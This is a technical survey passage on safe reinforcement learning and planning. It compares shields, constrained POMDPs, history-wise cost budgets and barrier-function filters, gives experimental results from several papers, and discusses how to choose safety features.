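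*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a related rule for agents that see the full state. After every reachable history, the expected future cost must stay within a limit that depends on the current state. The best policy may need memory. In the paper's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a third, where it can take a reward of 1 that adds a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in one starting state and 1 in the other. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward half the time, but one that forgets can never take it.

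Finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm for policies with memory. It approximates the set of reward and cost pairs that the agent can achieve from each state. The agent needs to remember only its current target pair, which it updates after each move. The algorithm may exceed each cost limit by a small tolerance, so it does not guarantee zero risk either.

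With a budget of zero, stochastic self-destruction can't occur. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if the expected cost is zero after every history the agent can reach.

### Safety filters that work on beliefs

Barrier functions, a tool from control theory, limit risk without solving the whole constrained problem. A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive for acceptable beliefs and negative for the others. For example, $h(b)$ could be 0.05 minus the probability that the agent is in a forbidden state. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, allow an action only if the next belief $b'$ satisfies

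$$h(b') - h(b) \ge -\alpha(h(b)),$$

where $\alpha(r)$ is smaller than $r$ for positive $r$. If $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the safety margin can shrink by at most half per step, so it never becomes negative. Among the allowed actions, the agent picks the one with the highest immediate reward. This takes little computation, but looking one step ahead may lead the agent to a belief where no action passes the test. The backward algorithm removes such dead ends in advance.

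A 5% risk limit at each moment can still allow a large total risk over a mission. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) therefore limits the probability of entering the forbidden region at any time up to $T$. It represents the belief by a large sample of possible states, called particles. One part of the controller steers towards the goal, and another adjusts the movement when necessary to reduce uncertainty about the robot's position. A safety filter then makes the smallest change that keeps a chosen share of the particles, such as 99%, out of the forbidden region until the next measurement. Conformal prediction converts this share into a probability that the robot itself stays out of the region.

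If the robot is safe with probability $1-\bar\delta$ between two measurements, the guarantee for $M$ intervals is $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. At 99% per interval, the guarantee for fifty intervals is about 61%. A 99% guarantee for all fifty would require about 99.98% per interval and at least roughly 5,000 particles. The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that the filter can always find an acceptable movement, and that a measurement never makes an acceptable belief unacceptable.

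Vahs and colleagues compared their controller with two tree-search solvers for constrained POMDPs, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, in 100 simulations of each of two tasks, with random starting positions. In the first task, a robot on a line must reach the middle without passing one end, but its sensor is most accurate at that end. In the second, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna.

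| Task | Method | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Line | Barrier method | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Line | CPOMCPOW, planning step 1 | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| Line | CPOMCPOW, planning step 0.1 | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| Line | CPFT-DPW, planning step 1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Line | CPFT-DPW, planning step 0.1 | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Plane | Barrier method | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Plane | CPOMCPOW, planning step 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
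| Plane | CPFT-DPW, planning step 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 0% |

In the line task, a shorter planning step made the tree-search solvers safer but less likely to reach the goal. Vahs and colleagues see this as a reason to run safety checks and planning at different rates. In the plane task, the solvers were as safe as the barrier method but never reached the goal.

The comparison favours the barrier method because constrained POMDP solvers address a different problem, which is to maximise reward under an expected-cost budget. The researchers had to translate the task for these solvers, using distances to the goal and to the forbidden region in place of probabilities. The solvers might have done better with a different translation.

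With the filter but no information gathering, the robot stayed safe in at least 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 51% on the line and 5% on the plane. With information gathering but no filter, it both stayed safe and reached the goal in 3% of runs on the line and 40% on the plane. The full controller also worked on a real robot floating on air bearings, which found its position by bumping into walls.

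### When zero risk is impossible

Poupart and colleagues argue that designers can rarely rule out a crash or system failure completely. If every route has a crash probability of at least 0.001, the safe region is empty and a shield cannot help. With a constrained POMDP, the designer can still find the lowest achievable risk, and then the best policy for any risk budget above it. The designer could leave the unavoidable fault out of the model to obtain a shield, but the guarantee would not cover that fault. Budgets also suit harms that build up gradually and are acceptable in small amounts, such as wheel damage.

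A shield is the better choice if zero risk is possible and the opponent's behavior can't be predicted. Some tasks call for both methods. The 2026 work on air missions removes forbidden strike corridors outright, but uses a cost for flights into closed airspace, because whether those flights happen depends on how the mission unfolds.

| | Shield on separated features | Constrained POMDP | Budget after every history | Barrier filter on beliefs |
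|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No violation in any run | Expected cost or violation probability within budget, on average over runs | Expected cost within budget after every reachable history | Violation probability below a limit over a fixed time |
| Opponent | Any behaviour | Needs a probability for each move, unless the budget is zero | Same as for a constrained POMDP | None in the work of Vahs and colleagues |
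| Observability | Agent must see all safety features exactly | Safety features may be hidden | Safety features may be hidden | Safety features may be hidden |
| Reward structure | Opponent must not affect reward; optimal only under further conditions | Any reward on states and actions | Any reward on states and actions | A goal to reach, with a separate controller that steers towards it |
| Cost of computation | Seconds for safety in the 2021 tests, plus an ordinary POMDP for reward | Harder than a POMDP of the same size; tree search handles large models but only estimates the cost | Search over histories, which may not finish | Small optimisation problem at each moment, after training the information-gathering part |

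## Can the agent learn what is rewarding while the restriction is in force?

In most of the examples so far, the planner is given the reward for each action and how often the sensor is right. An agent may instead have to learn these by trying actions and observing the results, which is called reinforcement learning. But an ordinary learner finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it.

The split into features helps because the backward algorithm needs only the values of $x^s$ and $y$ that can follow each action, not the numbers the agent has to learn. The designer of the sampling robot could solve its 84-state safety game before knowing how common good rocks were or what a sample was worth. The robot could then learn both during its trials, all of which would be equally safe.

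The list of possible transitions must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that can't. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield computed from a model with extra transitions still keeps the agent out of forbidden states. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, the list has to be exact, because an extra transition could make the goal seem reachable when it isn't.

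### Learning inside a permissive policy

Wen and colleagues combined learning with a permissive strategy in games without chance. Junges and colleagues did the same for MDPs with known transition probabilities but unknown costs. In one of their tests, a robot crosses a grid while avoiding a janitor who moves at random, and the robot's fuel use depends on the surface.

Their robot uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what the agent has just experienced. With a permissive policy $\omega$, the update is

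$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \omega(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The agent picks $a$ from $\omega(s)$, and the maximum also covers only allowed actions. This second restriction matters if the estimates start high to encourage exploration, as they do in this work. The agent never takes a forbidden action, so a high starting estimate for one would never come down, and it would inflate the estimates for earlier states.

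The safety rule in these tests permits a small probability of failure, so there is no largest permissive policy within which the agent can learn. The program therefore computes one safe permissive policy, learns the lowest-cost behaviour within it, excludes that behaviour, and repeats the process with another permissive policy. It stops when the cost meets a target or equals a lower bound, which it calculates by ignoring the safety rule.

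In the janitor test, with a collision limit of 10%, the first round found the lowest safe cost, 88.6, but the program could not confirm that this was optimal because the lower bound was only 84. In another test, a robot explorer had to stay in radio contact. After seven rounds, the best policy found had a cost of 78.2, compared with a true optimum of 72.9. The lower bound stayed at 0.42 because an explorer that never communicates uses hardly any energy. When the permitted risk is zero, one round of learning is enough, because the largest permissive policy contains every safe choice.

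### Two ways to connect a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the safe actions on a simplified model that omits details irrelevant to safety. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres. The learner must discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield can be computed without this information. The safety game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

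A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

With a preemptive shield, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so the usual convergence proofs still apply. These proofs require the learner to see everything that determines which actions are allowed. The reward POMDP of the 2021 method violates this condition because it leaves out $y$. A learner for the same game should therefore receive $x^s$ and $y$ along with its sensor readings. It could then also learn the opponent's habits from experience, if they were stable.

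When a post-posed shield replaces an action the learner chose, the designer must decide what reward to record for the original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing that choice or giving it the reward of the replacement. With either option, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Whether the agent is punished for an unsafe choice or receives the replacement action's reward can change what it learns. At the fork, the bridge is worth 10 and the detour 4. Suppose the opponent is on the bridge half the time, the agent can't see it, and the shield replaces an unsafe crossing with the detour. With a punishment of 10, choosing the bridge is worth $(10-10)/2 = 0$ on average, so the agent learns to take the detour. With the detour's reward instead, choosing the bridge is worth $(10+4)/2 = 7$ on average, so the agent keeps trying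 to cross.

The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a test on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route. In another test, the agent played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers from the simulator. This resembles the 2021 split because the shield had exact values for every safety feature. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.

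A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training, but adding it then can reduce the reward. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. This is likely because an agent trained without a shield learns to rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

### Learning within a cost budget

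*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) applies a similar split to learning with a cost budget. The agent sees the whole state, has no opponent, and must keep its expected cost within the budget in every episode, including the first. It starts with a correct model of the features that affect cost, but doesn't know the rewards or how the other features change.

A budget requires more of this model than almost-sure safety does. If two states differ only in features the model leaves out, each action must have the same cost in both states and give the same probabilities for the next values of the remaining features.

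In an example from the paper, the agent lands in situation 1 with probability 0.9 and in situation 2 otherwise. The risky action always has a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 1 only in situation 1. The cautious action has no cost and earns a reward of 1 only in situation 2. The cost budget is 0.1. The safety model doesn't distinguish the two situations, so a policy based on it can take the risky action at most 10% of the time in either. Taking it 10% of the time earns $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A policy that uses all the features takes the risky action only in situation 1, about 11% of the time, and earns 0.20.

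The agent needs to know the probability of situation 1 to calculate that 11%. Suppose its data are compatible with any value from 0.8 to 1, and it optimistically assumes 0.8. It then takes the risky action 12.5% of the time in situation 1, and its true expected cost is $0.9 \times 0.125 = 0.1125$, which exceeds the budget.

The most successful version of AlwaysSafe avoids this by testing the full-feature policy on the worst model compatible with the data. If the expected cost under that model is too high, the algorithm lowers the budget, computes a more cautious policy, and tests again. If no policy can meet the lowered budget, it uses the policy based on the safety model, which is always within the original budget. The full-feature policy is within budget with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the true model lies outside the range the algorithm considers.

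In three test environments, with results averaged over 100 runs, no version of AlwaysSafe exceeded the budget. In the two-situation example, only the version that lowers the budget reached the best reward safely. A simpler version, which tested the full-feature policy but never lowered the budget, used the safety model's policy throughout.

The third environment was a walk along a cliff, where a standard learner exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes. The cost there depends on every feature, so this environment doesn't test the benefit of dropping features. The results of the experiments are encouraging. However, according to the supplement by Simão and colleagues, the experiments used narrower ranges of plausible models than the theorem requires, so the proven guarantee doesn't cover the learned policies.

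### Learning when part of the state is hidden

The 2022 study of shielding under partial observability trained neural networks on six grid tasks from Junges, Jansen and Seshia. These include the rover with noisy sensors, the maze of traps and a chase in which the agent must catch a robot before it escapes. The largest task has 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute. The shields use belief supports, and the tasks are POMDPs without a strategic opponent, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning with the 2021 split.

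Carr and colleagues tested two aids separately. A state estimator gives the learner the current belief support as an extra input, while a shield removes unsafe actions. The main experiments used REINFORCE, which adjusts a neural network after complete episodes to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes, after which it was either removed at once or applied at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

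| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

These numbers must be totals over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. The paper labels them as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation. The agents without a shield therefore broke the rule in about 20% of episodes, even after training.

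Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly, and the agents received about as much reward as those that kept it. The abstract overstates the result by saying such agents remain safe, because five violations in 5,000 episodes is low but not zero. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical, but an agent that needs almost-sure safety has to keep it.

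Shields often helped the agents learn faster too. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it found the reward much more often. An unshielded learner did much worse than a shielded learner with ordinary observations, even when it received the belief support and the shield's list of safe actions as inputs.

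The benefit varied between tasks. When the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield rarely ruled out a useful action and improved learning only slightly. In the refuelling task, an unshielded agent could earn more than a shielded one if episodes were very short, because it risked running out of fuel in order to reach the goal in time.

### Who finds the split?

Carr and colleagues left the choice of safety features to the designer in their 2021 paper. They suggested automating this choice with structure learning, which infers from data which variables depend on which others.

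If the dependencies are already known, Simão and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the features. It starts with those that appear in the safety rule, adds every feature that directly influences one of them, and repeats until there is nothing to add. For the sampling robot, the procedure starts with the charge level. Recharging depends on the robot's room and the active station, so the procedure adds both. Rock quality influences none of these, so it is left out. The procedure would also add a clock, because the second machine may switch stations only every five steps. The 2021 paper lists no clock among the features and doesn't explain how its model keeps track of the five steps.

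Leaving a feature out of the safety game can void the guarantee. In the four-step corridor with a charger at each end, the robot's battery holds five units. Suppose the designer forgets that only one charger works at a time and builds a safety game in which both always work. The robot has just recharged at the left end, and the opponent activates the right charger. A valuable rock lies one step from the left end. The faulty game allows the robot to walk to the rock, sample it and return, which uses three units. The left charger is now off, and the robot has two units left but is four steps from the working charger. It is certain to run out of power, although the permissive policy allowed every action it took.

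Learning makes this kind of mistake more dangerous because the agent searches the allowed actions for those that earn the most reward. If the rock is valuable, that search can lead the agent to the mistake.

A more cautious safety game would assume that either charger could be off at any step. No visit to a charger would then be certain to refill the battery, so the safe region would be empty and the designer would know that something was missing.

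Structure learning could help find such features, but data can't prove that a feature is irrelevant. If a dependency shows up in one step out of 10,000 on average, 5,000 independent steps have about a 61% chance of containing no sign of it. The opponent might also keep the same charger active throughout data collection. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) goes further and infers the shield's model while the agent acts. Such a model may lack a danger the agent has not yet met, so it can't guarantee safety from the first step.

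Data are therefore more useful for adding features than for removing them. Including an unnecessary feature that the agent sees exactly makes the safety game larger but does not reduce safety. To leave a feature out, the designer needs reason to believe it can never affect safety.
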